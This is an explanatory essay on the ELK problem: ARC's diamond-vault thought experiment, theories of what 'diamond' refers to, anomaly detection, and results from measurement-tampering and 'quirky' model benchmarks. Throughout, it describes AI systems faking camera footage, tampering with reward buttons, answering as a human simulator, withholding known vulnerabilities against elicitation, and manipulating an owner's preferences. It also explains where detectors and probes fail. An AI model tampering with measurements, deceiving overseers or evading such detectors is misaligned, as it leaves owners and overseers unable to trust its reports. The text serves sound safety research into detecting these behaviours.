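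Christiano and colleagues explain that all six break the normal causal structure of the world, and that things still look normal only because someone did extra work. A moving picture in front of a camera could show almost anything, so it will show people going about their business only if somebody made sure of that. Normally nobody has to arrange this, because the people themselves produce the camera's image.

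The reporter doesn't have to explain what happened instead. Its answer could even be that the footage looks normal by chance, as long as it doesn't present the normal explanation as true. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance this would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. One of their reasons is that by the time it's ambiguous whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

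### The chair, the ship and the strawberry

The ELK report applies this to ordinary objects. In one example, an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, while people think of solid things that stay put. A person asks whether this is the same chair they were sitting on a minute ago. The AI should say "yes", even though its model may have no single object for the chair. In the person's model, being the same chair explains why the chair at 7:06 looks like the one at 7:05.

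If someone removed the chair at 7:05 and put an identical one in its place, it would be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. This fits the history reading, since the new chair matches the old one in appearance, use and material. Christiano and colleagues then consider a case where someone replaces the chair piece by piece within the same minute. They allow that it may be unclear whether this is the "same" chair, but it would still be wrong to say that nothing has happened to it.

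Christiano and colleagues treat the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks over many years, in the same way. They don't much care whether it is the same ship, as long as the reporter correctly explains that it keeps its shape because people choose new parts that resemble the old ones. They give up the history reading of "the same ship" but keep the interest in causal history that made it attractive. This approach also helps with the slow robbery. Even if "Is it still my diamond?" has no clear answer, the owner can ask "Has it just been sitting there?", and the answer is clearly no.

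This works only if people have some idea of what normally happens to a thing. A person's body also replaces much of its material over the years, but we don't usually think of this as somebody copying the person. The distinction between this normal replacement and a slow substitution has to come from people's beliefs about how bodies work.

In the strawberry example, people ask an AI to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. Christiano and colleagues don't think the reporter needs to say whether the result is really a strawberry, because it isn't clear which arrangements of atoms count. They suggest asking where it came from. The answer might be that somebody picked it from a plant, which grew from a seed of another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. If the AI assembled it from atoms, this explanation fails at the first step.

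The strawberry example fits a version of the kind reading in which origin matters as well as structure, so a perfect copy may not count. It also uses the history reading's method of tracing things back. We could trace a diamond to a jeweller and then to a mine, which would distinguish a mined diamond from one that an AI grew in the vault. But this answers the woman's question only if she cares where diamonds come from. If she wants something to cut glass, a truthful account of the stone's origin wouldn't help her.

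### Miasma

In the hardest example for a theory of reference, an AI believes that viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. Christiano and colleagues say they would never accept this as a convincing counterexample to a training method, because the overseers' idea of miasma isn't rich enough to give unambiguous answers. They call what the reporter should say a philosophical question, but they do say what they would intuitively want.

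If ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only explanation the overseers have for that pattern, the reporter should say that miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues think the reporter should use "miasma" for whatever real thing produces such patterns. But if a terrorist poisoned everyone on the guest list, the reporter shouldn't blame miasma, even though the overseers would.

These answers combine the role and kind readings. "Miasma" refers to whatever usually makes people at the same gathering ill, even though most of what the overseers believe about it is false. The poison has the same effect at this party but a different nature from the usual cause, so it isn't miasma. Putnam reasons in much the same way about the metal that Archimedes couldn't have told from gold.

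The answer about the virus is open to doubt, because "miasma", like "phlogiston", may have referred to nothing. If the overseers learned about viruses, they might well conclude that there had never been any miasma, and on Chalmers's account of their concept the right answer would then be "no". A "yes" could also mislead them if they responded by perfuming the room instead of keeping sick guests away. ARC seems right to classify the case as borderline, which limits how much anyone can infer from it.

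### Machines in Bob's brain

Two further examples differ only in what people expect to be able to explain. In one, Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7". Tiny machines in his brain had changed the electric field around a neuron, which led him to say it. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as an explanation, because people don't expect a better one. They treat the machines like details of neuron chemistry that people also don't understand.

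In the other example, Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". This time people do have an explanation, which is that Bob learned the answer and is inclined to be honest. If somebody has replaced part of his brain with a machine that works out the answer and makes him say it, the reporter mustn't say that he said "Paris" because he learned it in school.

The machine does what Bob's memory used to do, so the role reading alone can't explain the mistake. Christiano and colleagues say that people's explanation corresponds to the usual mechanism by which Bob recalls facts, even if nobody knows how that mechanism works. This is the kind reading, applied to a process in the brain instead of a substance. The mention of school also makes the explanation partly a claim about Bob's past. A harder case would be a medical implant that stores what Bob learned in school before an injury.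 "He learned it in school" would then be at least partly true, although the mechanism has changed.

### Only the distinctions people already draw

The examples suggest a view on which causes in the world settle the answer, but only along distinctions that people's own model already makes. Let $h$ be the full causal history and $\pi(h)$ the description of it in the human's model, which treats everything that people can't explain as chance. Then

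$$\text{right answer} = F(\pi(h)),$$

where $F$ depends on the question. For Bob's "7", ordinary brain chemistry and the machines have the same $\pi(h)$, so the reporter can give the same answer for both. For "Paris", they have different descriptions, because the human's model includes a memory that the machine has replaced.

In the Alignment Research Center's announcement thread, Christiano similarly says that translating between two models hides some details that matter for prediction, and that these details turn into noise, which is perhaps very surprising. He doesn't think most weird situations lie outside the translation.

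An internalist can accept much of this, since the distinctions are in people's heads. But which histories fall on each side of a distinction can depend on the outside world. The human's model might just contain "the usual way that Bob remembers things", and what this covers depends on how Bob's brain works. In the thread, Christiano gives a similar account of the diamond. He asks people to think of the thing "out there in the world" that they would *usually* refer to by saying that the diamond is sitting there and nothing weird has happened to it. A truthful reporter tells them whether that thing happened. This is compatible with either an externalist account of what they usually refer to or a rule in their heads that picks it out.

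This view also changes the case of the two women whose vaults hold stones of the twin substance. ARC wouldn't require an answer to "Is it a diamond?", but either woman could ask whether her stone came from the same sort of place as the stones she learned the word from. The twin would get an ordinary "yes" on her planet, while the woman on Earth would get a "no" because such stones don't normally occur there. The reporter can give the women different answers about identical stones without deciding what "diamond" means, because each woman's question refers to the stones she learned the word from.

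The drawback of this view is that a machine can hide its influence in whatever people treat as chance. If Alice uses Bob's number to decide which guard gets the night off, a machine that makes Bob say "7" has chosen the guard, but "randomness" is still an acceptable report. Christiano and colleagues admit that narrow elicitation can't distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand.

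Christiano and colleagues give the example of a ten-second advertisement that leads someone, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. They propose comparing many futures that look equally good to the person beforehand, rather than making the reporter detect the advertisement's effect. In almost all of these futures, the person sees some other advertisement and doesn't want the paperclips, which is a reason to distrust the one future where they do. Christiano and colleagues call this idea plausible but far from finished, and say the comparison might need more than a solution to ELK.

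### Is the answer really "out there"?

Several people questioned these assumptions in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement. Charlie Steiner objected that whether a diamond is the same one isn't simply "out there in the diamond", because it depends on how people define "the same diamond". He didn't object to collecting some judgments that people make competently and eliciting information relevant to them. But he worried about assuming that people are competent at every judgment of interest until something goes wrong, especially if an AI is searching for cases where the details of their definitions matter.

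ARC's suggested way of scoring answers makes this worry more pressing. If a look-alike stone counts as a borderline case, answering "yes" carries no penalty, so an AI searching for plans that get a "yes" might prefer one that leaves a look-alike in the vault. Asking about causes would expose the plan, since someone had to make the stone and put it there. But people would have to ask that question about every plan, and about every other borderline outcome the search might find.

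Mark Xu of ARC, who co-wrote the report, replied in the same thread that a diamond question counts as narrow if the state of the world always resolves it. He suggested treating the claim that it always does as an empirical claim about diamonds. The experiments with look-alike gold suggest that this claim is false for some imaginable stones, though it may hold in nearly all the situations an AI would bring about if it weren't looking for exceptions.

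Xu also described the right answer as roughly the one people would give if the sensors were "working as intended". This deals with the screen, because a working camera with a clear view would show an empty pedestal. It doesn't deal with a look-alike stone that was already on the pedestal when the footage began, because a working camera would show something the woman would call a diamond. ARC can still count the quick swap as a robbery, since a working camera would have recorded it.

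Ramana Kumar raised a more basic objection. He doubted Xu's claim that there could be a clear fact about whether the diamond was there even if no set of observations would let a human detect it. But he thought the answer depended on which observations one allows. If tiny robots filter what people see, for example, people might want to disable the robots before looking.

Christiano answered that ARC has no precise definition of "no ambiguity". But he thought it was easy to describe a world where the diamond is clearly gone and nothing a person could do would reveal this. We could imagine a simple universe, such as the Game of Life, work out which of its features normally lead people to believe in diamonds, and then check whether those features are present.

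### A glider that people can't see

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives a step if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step. A glider is a group of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid as its cells die and others come alive.

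In ARC's example, the predictor knows these rules and assigns probabilities to complete histories of the cells. The people in this universe see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain these numbers with a short list of objects. One object, which they call D, has size 5 and moves diagonally. They also have a category, "Active", for confusing activity.

Suppose the numbers change just as they would if a D were moving through. Two histories of the cells fit the numbers equally well, one with a glider and one without one, in which scattered live cells happen to produce the same counts. The predictor gives the history with the glider a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.7. From the counts alone, the people would be 99% sure that they had seen a D.

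ARC's intended translator adds up the probability of every history that contains the cell pattern for D:

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3.$$

The human simulator works out what people would believe in each history and averages the results. Both histories look the same to them, so it gets

$$0.3 \times 0.99 + 0.7 \times 0.99 = 0.99.$$

This supports Christiano's reply to Kumar. The people can't distinguish the two histories by looking at the counts, but the histories differ in their cells, and only one contains a glider. The difference seems unambiguous to someone who can see the whole grid.

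However, ARC reaches this result by stipulating the link between the object and the cells. The intended translator uses the function `convert_pattern`, which takes an object's name and returns the corresponding pattern. Christiano and colleagues describe what the function returns but not how anyone would find it. Putnam, Farkas and Chalmers would each choose the pattern differently.

Scattered cells don't move together as one object, so the choice hardly matters for them, as with a screen. But it matters a lot if the second history contains a different arrangement of five cells that moves like a glider and passes every test these people could devise. The actual rules might not allow one, but we can imagine slightly different rules. If D means whatever has the same pattern as the samples, the translator should still answer 0.3. If D means any object of size 5 that moves diagonally, the translator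 should answer 1, which is close to the human simulator's answer.

Even the ordinary glider requires a decision of this kind. It goes through four shapes as it moves and can travel in four directions, so a program that looks for gliders in a single frame has to recognize 16 arrangements of cells. We group these together because a moving glider passes through four of them, and the other 12 are the same shapes facing other directions. Someone has to write either that reason or the list of 16 into `convert_pattern`.

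`convert_pattern` also cannot give Putnam's answer to Twin Earth, because its only input is the name of an object. It returns the same pattern for two people who use the same name, even if one learned "D" from gliders and the other from look-alikes. To distinguish them as Putnam does, the function would need a second input that specifies the samples from which each person learned the word.

ARC later tried to find the pattern instead of assuming it. *Finding gliders in the game of life* looks for the "reason" behind particular correlations in a model's output, such as those between the readings of sensors that a glider might pass. ARC says the same approach would apply to identifying a strawberry in a model of quantum field theory. This resembles the treatment of miasma, where the word stands for whatever actually produces the pattern people notice. If only gliders had produced the correlations,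 a look-alike would be a different reason, and the method would favor the kind reading. If gliders and look-alikes had both produced them, there would be two reasons, and someone would have to decide whether D covers both.

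## Can a trained reporter tell the two worlds apart?

A reporter has only the question and the predictor's internal state to work with. If $s$ is that state and $q$ is the question, the answer is a function $R(s, q)$, so for any two worlds A and B,

$$s_A = s_B \;\Rightarrow\; R(s_A, q) = R(s_B, q).$$

If the predictor is in the same state in both worlds, no training can produce a reporter that answers differently in them. The faked-camera case avoids this limit because only the woman's state is the same. The predictor has processed a different action sequence in each world, one of which puts a screen in front of the lens.

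In other cases the predictor's state is the same too. The predictor computes its state from the earlier footage and the planned actions. If a look-alike stone was on the pedestal before the first frame and the plan never touches it, these inputs could be the same as they would be with a real diamond. In a similar example from Friedl and colleagues, an AI answers questions about the weather from a station's reports, and the wind gauge jams at "no wind". If the AI learns about the jam, it can rely on the other measurements or on how windy the place usually is, but otherwise its input is the same as on a calm day.

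The overlap can also be partial. If the two worlds are equally likely, the best possible reporter is right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_A, P_B)\big),$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the distributions of the predictor's state in the two worlds. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With a distance of 0.2, even a perfect reporter is right only 60% of the time.

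This limit matters for the two women who learned "diamond" from different substances. If their planets look the same on camera, predictors trained only on footage could be duplicates, as the women are. Reporters attached to those predictors would give the same answer about the same stone. Even if Putnam is right that one woman should hear "yes" and the other "no", the reporters couldn't give those different answers.

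### Asking for the reason

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes a way to avoid translating "diamond" at all. The method has three steps:

- Collect trusted episodes in which the camera shows a diamond because the diamond really stayed in the vault.
- Explain, in terms of the predictor's weights and inputs, why it forecasts that picture in those episodes.
- When a new plan leads to the same picture, check whether the same explanation applies.

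In ARC's example, the picture normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, this explanation fails, since the picture stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. It also fails if the robber tampers with the camera, or even if the fake is a replica with every atom in the right place. Atoms normally stay put because small disturbances can't move them far, but with the replica, a huge disturbance happened to leave the arrangement unchanged.

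Trusted episodes may have several explanations, and a few may involve tampering that nobody noticed. ARC therefore considers every set of reasons that accounts for nearly all the trusted episodes. If any of these sets doesn't explain the new picture, the detector flags the plan.

For example, suppose undisturbed diamonds account for 90% of the trusted pictures, stopped thieves for 9.99% and unnoticed screens for 0.01%. The overseers are confident that bad reasons make up at most 0.1%. A set that covers the other 99.9% has to include undisturbed diamonds and stopped thieves but can omit screens, so the detector flags a screen. But if stopped thieves account for only 0.05% of the trusted pictures, a set can omit them too, and the detector also flags a plan in which a guard stops a thief.

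ARC considers this a serious problem because the detector could flag a clever new defense as readily as it flags tampering. Commenting on Christiano's forum version (paulfchristiano, 2022), a reader called Vaniver objected that important cases typically require unusual reasons, as when we want an AI to find a safe cancer cure.

ARC's tentative solution uses a second sensor alongside the camera, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and looks for the earliest point where the causal histories of the two readings meet. Both histories pass through the diamond being safe when nobody tries to steal it or a guard stops the thief, but not when a robber tampers with both sensors. ARC has mostly put this idea aside until it has a better account of explanations, which it still can't define precisely.

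### What counts as the same reason?

An anomaly detector flags the screen on any theory of what "diamond" means, so the dispute about reference doesn't matter in that case. It also flags a swap for another genuine diamond, which the kind reading would miss. In effect, it replaces "Is there a diamond?" with "Did this picture come about in the usual way?", much as ARC's list of causal histories suggested. But the woman can't tell from a warning whether there is a diamond, because a new defense could also have triggered it.

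The dispute returns when we ask what makes two reasons the same. Let $D$ be the trusted episodes. The test has the same form as Putnam's rule:

$$x \text{ is normal} \iff \mathrm{reason}(x)\;\,\mathrm{same}_R\;\,\mathrm{reason}(D).$$

The trusted episodes are like the samples from which someone learned the word. If every trusted episode had used a screen, a screen would be the normal reason for the picture. Like Putnam's "same kind", the relation $\mathrm{same}_R$ is incomplete until we say which differences matter.

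Suppose each woman's detector uses trusted episodes from her own planet, and each vault has always held a stone of the twin substance. If a detector's explanation is only that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, the stone passes on both planets. If the explanation on Earth also includes how carbon bends light, the stone fails there. On the other planet, the equally detailed explanation includes how the twin substance bends light, so the stone passes. The less detailed explanation gives Farkas's verdict and the more detailed one gives Putnam's. The detector can use the extra detail only if the predictor represents it.

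A second sensor doesn't remove this choice. Together, the readings of a camera and a pressure plate indicate something like "a stone of this appearance and weight is on the pedestal", which is also true of a good look-alike.

### Experiments with false measurements

ARC suggested testing the method on small problems first. In one, a 100-by-100 Game of Life grid has two sensors, at (25, 25) and (75, 75). In training, the second sensor fires 200 steps after the first because a single glider travels from one to the other. The detector must flag cases where two separate gliders produce the same pair of readings. ARC expects ordinary ELK methods to solve such problems easily, because there is little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn than the direct translator.

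Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, then drew on ARC's ideas to build larger tests with language models. If all of an example's measurements look good, they call it a real positive when the outcome is also good and a fake positive when the outcome is bad. The model learns to predict the measurements, and a detector must then tell real positives from fake ones without labels for the untrusted examples.

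They score detectors by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. For comparison, they also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, on the true labels. The table also gives the model's AUROC for predicting individual measurements.

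| Dataset | What the label records | Predicting measurements | Detecting fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs about a diamond in a vault | Whether a list still contains a "Diamond" object | 0.97 | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Whether the company really has the money, according to GPT-4 | 0.92 | The best technique beats the baselines but is far from perfect |
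| Instructions for rewriting a text | Whether the last condition in the instructions holds | 0.84 | The best technique beats the baselines but not the probe trained on true labels |
| Programs with test cases | Whether the program is correct | 0.77 | No technique clearly beats the baselines |

Roger and colleagues describe the diamond results inconsistently, saying in one place that no technique comes close to the probe trained on true labels and in another that four do. The result for program correctness is easier to interpret. A detector can't recover information that the model doesn't have, and the models predicted both the test results and the true labels poorly. Roger and colleagues give these poor predictions as the main reason that every detector did badly.

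When tampering only partly works, the measurements disagree. One of the better techniques trains a probe to distinguish these cases from trusted ones. Roger and colleagues then apply the probe to examples where all the measurements look good. They didn't test any of their techniques against an AI that was trying to avoid detection.

### Models with two ways of answering

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested whether a model's internal state still contains the truth when its output is wrong. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, the model learns to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high when the prompt contains "Bob".

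They then trained linear probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The probes could learn to track either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to output, since these are the same for Alice. This is a small-scale version of the ambiguity between the direct translator and the human simulator.

Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer. The best method had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. It recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two probes, or 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead, so the result depended on which layer the experimenters chose.

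Probes trained separately on correct answers for each also recovered the truth almost as well from Bob's prompts (0.862) as from Alice's (0.867). An anomaly detector trained only on Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from hers with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

This last result was somewhat inflated. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors were just noticing that Alice's name was missing. They used 16 names for each way of answering and tested on names that weren't in the detectors' training data. This made detection harder on nearly every dataset. Without access to test examples, the best detectors averaged 0.85 on the model Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. They often worked almost perfectly on arithmetic, but many results for Llama on other subjects were close to chance. In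 some of those cases, Llama hadn't properly learned to answer in two ways, so there was little to detect.

The detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob gave the same answer as when they disagreed. The best Mistral detector scored 0.86 when they agreed and 0.84 when they disagreed. A method that looks for unusual reasons should behave this way, but the result also means that a warning is weak evidence of a wrong answer. In the vault, such a detector might be as likely to flag a guard who foils a thief in a new way as to flag a screen.

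### Results since 2025

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by examining the model's internal activations and by using only its outputs.

A harder set of tests gave worse results. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied methods that train without labels or with labels only for easier tasks. They found that no method reliably handled any of three conditions that are likely in practice:

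- Some other feature of the examples stands out to the model more than truth does.
- Nearly all the training examples have the same label.
- Some questions have no definite answer.

In a dataset of political statements, for instance, most methods found the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. A predictor trained on camera footage could easily represent what the camera shows more prominently than what is in the vault. Canavan and colleagues also wanted methods to give intermediate scores to questions with no definite answer, such as political value judgments, and confident scores to mathematical solutions. This condition matters for a look-alike stone because a reporter that fails it might give a confident "yes" or "no" even if the woman's concept doesn't settle the matter. Combining several methods helped only partly.

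Researchers have also tried more flexible reporters than a linear probe. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes two earlier systems, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, that train a separate decoder to interpret a model's activations. Its own method trains a second persona inside the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that it will later answer as if its evaluator were ideal. This doesn't settle what an ideal evaluator would call a diamond in the vault case.

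*Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes on a large, varied set of falsehoods and uses the probes to look for sabotage by AI agents. The labels depend only on the context, so researchers can reuse the data for different models without finding out what each model believes.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a newer test model that finds vulnerabilities in code but withholds them in some situations. The model resisted every elicitation method in the evaluation, although its written reasoning contained evidence of the solution it was withholding. The probes' success on the quirky models therefore doesn't show that probes would work on a model trained to resist elicitation.

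### What the labels assume

In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance what a correct answer was. In the diamond programs, Roger and colleagues count the diamond as safe if the list contains any object of the type "Diamond" at the end. We could label the same programs in other ways:

| Reading | The diamond counts as safe if |
|---|---|
| Appearance | All the measurements look good |
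| Role | The list contains something as hard and shiny as a diamond |
| Kind | The list contains an object of the type "Diamond" |
| History | The list contains the original object |

The benchmark uses the kind reading, so the label would still be "safe" if a robber replaced the original object with another of the same type. Decoys don't count, even though some are as hard as a diamond. We could train a probe on each set of labels, and a model that follows the programs closely might well contain enough information for all four. High scores would show that the model represents each distinction, but not which one the woman is asking about.

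Roger and colleagues also excluded cases from their test set in which the diamond is still there but at least one measurement would have looked good even without it. A diamond detector should approve such a case, while a tampering detector should flag it. They excluded these cases because either kind of detector could remove an AI's incentive to tamper. But without these cases, a high score doesn't show which kind of detector a technique has found.

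Four of the quirky datasets raise a similar problem, because their prompts ask what the character thinks. One asks whether Bob thinks a certain city is the capital of its region. Bob has learned to say "yes" whenever the city is the region's largest, so "yes" could be a true answer about Bob even if the city isn't the capital. Mallen and colleagues count that answer as untruthful because they take the question to be about the city.

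None of these experiments gives the same stone to two people who learned "diamond" from different samples. Researchers could build such a test by adding each person's samples to the model's input, but they would have to choose between Putnam's and Farkas's answers before they could label the examples.

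## Which answer does alignment need?

Researchers must decide what counts as a diamond before they can label training data for a reporter, and philosophers haven't agreed on an answer. Researchers can narrow the choice by asking what an AI would do with each answer. Suppose the vault's AI searches for plans and chooses the one with the highest probability of a "yes" to "Is the diamond safe?" Each reading of "diamond" then gives the AI a different target.

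### Guarding the diamond or putting up a screen

Suppose the AI has two plans. The first is to guard the diamond, which keeps it safe with probability 0.9. If guarding fails, the camera shows an empty pedestal, so the probability that the diamond looks safe is also 0.9. The second is to ignore the thief and put a screen in front of the lens. The diamond then looks safe with probability 1 but is safe with probability 0.

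On the appearance reading, the probability of "yes" is 0.9 if the AI guards the diamond and 1 if it puts up the screen, so it puts up the screen. On the role, kind and history readings, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0, so it guards the diamond. With better guards, the AI would still prefer the screen on the appearance reading unless guarding never failed. On the other readings, it would guard the diamond even if guarding worked only once in a hundred times.

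Because the AI searches through many plans, wrong "yes" answers do more damage than their frequency suggests. Suppose the reporter wrongly gives a confident "yes" to one bad plan in 100,000. An AI that searches a million bad plans will find about ten of these, and each will beat guarding. If the reporter wrongly said "no" to good plans at the same rate, the AI would lose about ten good plans in a million and could use any of the others.

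### Apricots, buttons and strawberries

The argument against goals about appearances is older than ELK. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes it in Arbital's *Environmental goals*, using the example of an AI that is supposed to put an apricot on a plate. The AI receives a video feed and is rewarded whenever a human observer sees an apricot and presses a button. This works until the AI can easily make fake apricots, take control of the button, change how a press affects its input, or take over the reward input.

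Arbital turns this into a toy problem. Let $E_1$ be 1 if there is an apricot on the plate and 0 otherwise, and let $R$ be the reward. At first, the designers limit the AI's actions so that it can't cheat, and during this phase $R = E_1$. When they relax the limits, some of the new actions produce $R = 1$ while $E_1 = 0$, and these actions are easier than getting apricots. With ordinary training, we would expect the AI to switch to them. The problem is to find a training method that makes the AI keep pursuing $E_1$ and use its new abilities to do so more effectively. Without the requirement to use the new abilities, the designers could simply stop the AI from learning. They also can't give it a sensor that it will never be able to interfere with, because it might then learn to pursue that sensor's reading instead of apricots.

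Yudkowsky considers two approaches. One is to identify the apricot as a hidden cause of what the AI sees and make that cause the goal. The other is to let the AI find ways of cheating, tell it each time that it cheated, and hope it learns not to tamper in general. He thinks the second is closer to something people could try, but that it might only train the AI not to interfere with its own signals. He would have more hope for the first kind of AI if somebody else tampered with the button. Similarly, in the vault, an AI that had learned only not to put up screens itself might do nothing about a thief's screen.

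MIRI called this the problem of "generalizable environment goals" in its research agenda, and Christiano and colleagues list it among the earlier problems most relevant to their own.

Defining the goal as a cause of the picture doesn't specify which cause. In Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, a teacher shows an AI a strawberry through a webcam. The teacher wants to convey that some nearby cause of the pixels is a strawberry, so that the AI won't hold a picture up to the webcam instead. But a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the stone, the lamp, the lens and the owner's decision to buy a camera. If there is a screen in front of the camera, it is a nearer cause of the picture than anything on the pedestal.

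An internalist can reply that only the woman's own model determines which of these causes matter. She cares about the stone and not the lamp because of how she thinks about the vault, and we couldn't learn this from a complete physical description of the vault. *The Pointers Problem* calls it a "type error" to talk about a person's values "actually being satisfied" outside that person's model.

This reply doesn't bring back the appearance reading, because whether the stone she cares about is there still depends on the vault.

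The AI still has to find out what is in her model, and watching her choices isn't enough. As *The Pointers Problem* notes, someone can care about the happiness of people whom their choices will never affect. Similarly, if the woman has never had to choose between a diamond and a look-alike, nothing she has done shows whether she would accept the look-alike.

### Three replacement stones

The role, kind and history readings agree about the screen but not about replacements. Suppose the AI can also let the thief take the original and put another stone on the pedestal. It has plenty of spares, so this plan leaves a stone on the pedestal with probability 0.99. The AI can carry out only one plan. The table shows the probability of a "yes" on each reading, with the history reading again applied to "the diamond" and the others to "a diamond".

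| Plan | Appearance | Role | Kind | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the original | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Put up a screen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap in an equally good mined diamond | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Swap in a perfect laboratory-grown diamond | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 (0 if natural origin counts) | 0 |
| Swap in a look-alike that passes ordinary tests | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

On the role reading, the AI prefers any of the three replacements to guarding the original. On the kind reading, it prefers only the mined diamond and perhaps the laboratory-grown one. It guards the original only on the history reading.

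Whether a replacement does harm depends on the owner. A woman whose diamond was her grandmother's would object to all three replacements. An investor who accepts the mined diamond might refuse the laboratory-grown one because it would sell for less. Someone who just wants to wear something that sparkles might accept the look-alike.

A "yes" is harmful when it leads the AI to choose a plan the owner would reject if she knew about it. A "no" to a plan she would have accepted is a false alarm. To compare these errors, suppose a stone the owner accepts is worth 1 to her and anything else is worth 0. If the AI uses the role reading for the owner of the heirloom, she gets 0 when she could have had 0.9. If it uses the history reading for the owner who would accept a look-alike, she gets 0.9 when she could have had 0.99. If the AI doesn't know which owner it is working for, replacing the stone is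 better only if it is more than about 91% sure that she would accept a look-alike ($0.9/0.99 \approx 0.91$).

False alarms can still do harm. If guarding worked only 10% of the time, the history reading would leave the second owner 0.89 worse off, and replacing the stone would be better whenever the AI was more than about 10% sure that she would accept it. But false alarms are easier to correct than a mistaken "yes" after a swap, which gives the owner no reason to object. If the AI says it can't protect her diamond, she can reply that a replacement would do.

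### Sameness of kind, or filling the role?

The best argument for strict sameness of kind is that an AI can't meet the standard just by getting better at imitation. This matters more for people than for stones. In ARC's example of automata that look like humans, a convincing enough automaton might fill a neighbor's role in someone's life, but it wouldn't be a human being. An AI that had to keep humans safe, in the strict sense of "human", therefore couldn't meet that goal with automata.

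However, the standard permits swapping one member of a kind for another, so it would allow an AI to replace someone's child with a different child, which would be monstrous. It also rules out substitutes that an owner would be happy with, and somebody still has to decide whether a laboratory-grown diamond counts as a diamond.

The role reading fits how people often value things for what they do. Someone who needs to cut glass has no reason to care where the stone came from. The role reading is also stricter than it may seem, because a role can include effects that nobody checks. A wax apricot might fool the observer in Yudkowsky's example, but it doesn't fill the role of an apricot for someone who expects to eat it.

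The role is only as detailed as the person's model, though, and an AI that searches through enough plans may find something that does everything she has thought of and still isn't what she wants. Suppose the AI steals the replacement diamond from her neighbor. The stone fills the role and is of the right kind, but she would be horrified. The history reading rules out this plan but not others like it. The AI might protect the original diamond by locking up everyone in town, and the reporter's answer that the diamond is safe would be true. A question about the diamond covers only one of the things she cares about, however we read "diamond".

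### Would she accept it if she knew everything?

We could instead have the reporter say whether the woman would accept the plan if she knew every relevant fact about it. This separates what her word applies to from what she wants. After learning all about the look-alike, she might say, "That isn't a diamond, but I'm happy with it." Different owners could also get different results under this standard, without anyone first settling what "diamond" refers to.

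Christiano and colleagues think that a direct version of this question, "How good are the consequences?", is far outside what narrow elicitation can answer. They sketch a way to reach an informed judgment in small steps. In the vault example, the woman considers the people she might be tomorrow under different plans and asks the reporter ordinary questions about what happened to each. If one missed a meal and another didn't, she may prefer to let the one who ate decide. That person then chooses between their own possible successors, and so on. The AI predicts this long series of choices, and the last person in it judges the plan. Each person has to judge only the next step, and people later in the series may understand things that the woman doesn't. She can also choose someone else who she thinks would decide more wisely than she would.

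The informed person is then the last person in the series, whom the woman may be wrong to trust. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a series of 100 steps has a 37% chance of avoiding every mistake. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same sort of risk, since people's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. Although the risk is familiar, the last person could still be wrong.

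The conditions under which people think also matter. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, a slightly different atmosphere slowly impairs people's judgment in a way an onlooker wouldn't notice. If most possible atmospheres did this, we couldn't find the informed answer by taking the majority view across all of them. They would favor the conditions most like the ones humans are adapted to.

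Informing someone can also manipulate them. Suppose the AI swaps the heirloom and then shows the owner a film that makes her stop caring about her grandmother's stone. Afterwards she might approve of the plan even if she knew everything about it. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues would have possible futures judged by people outside them, so that the AI gains nothing by making the people in those futures easy to please. The owner can hear about both the swap and the film before either happens, and reject the plan.

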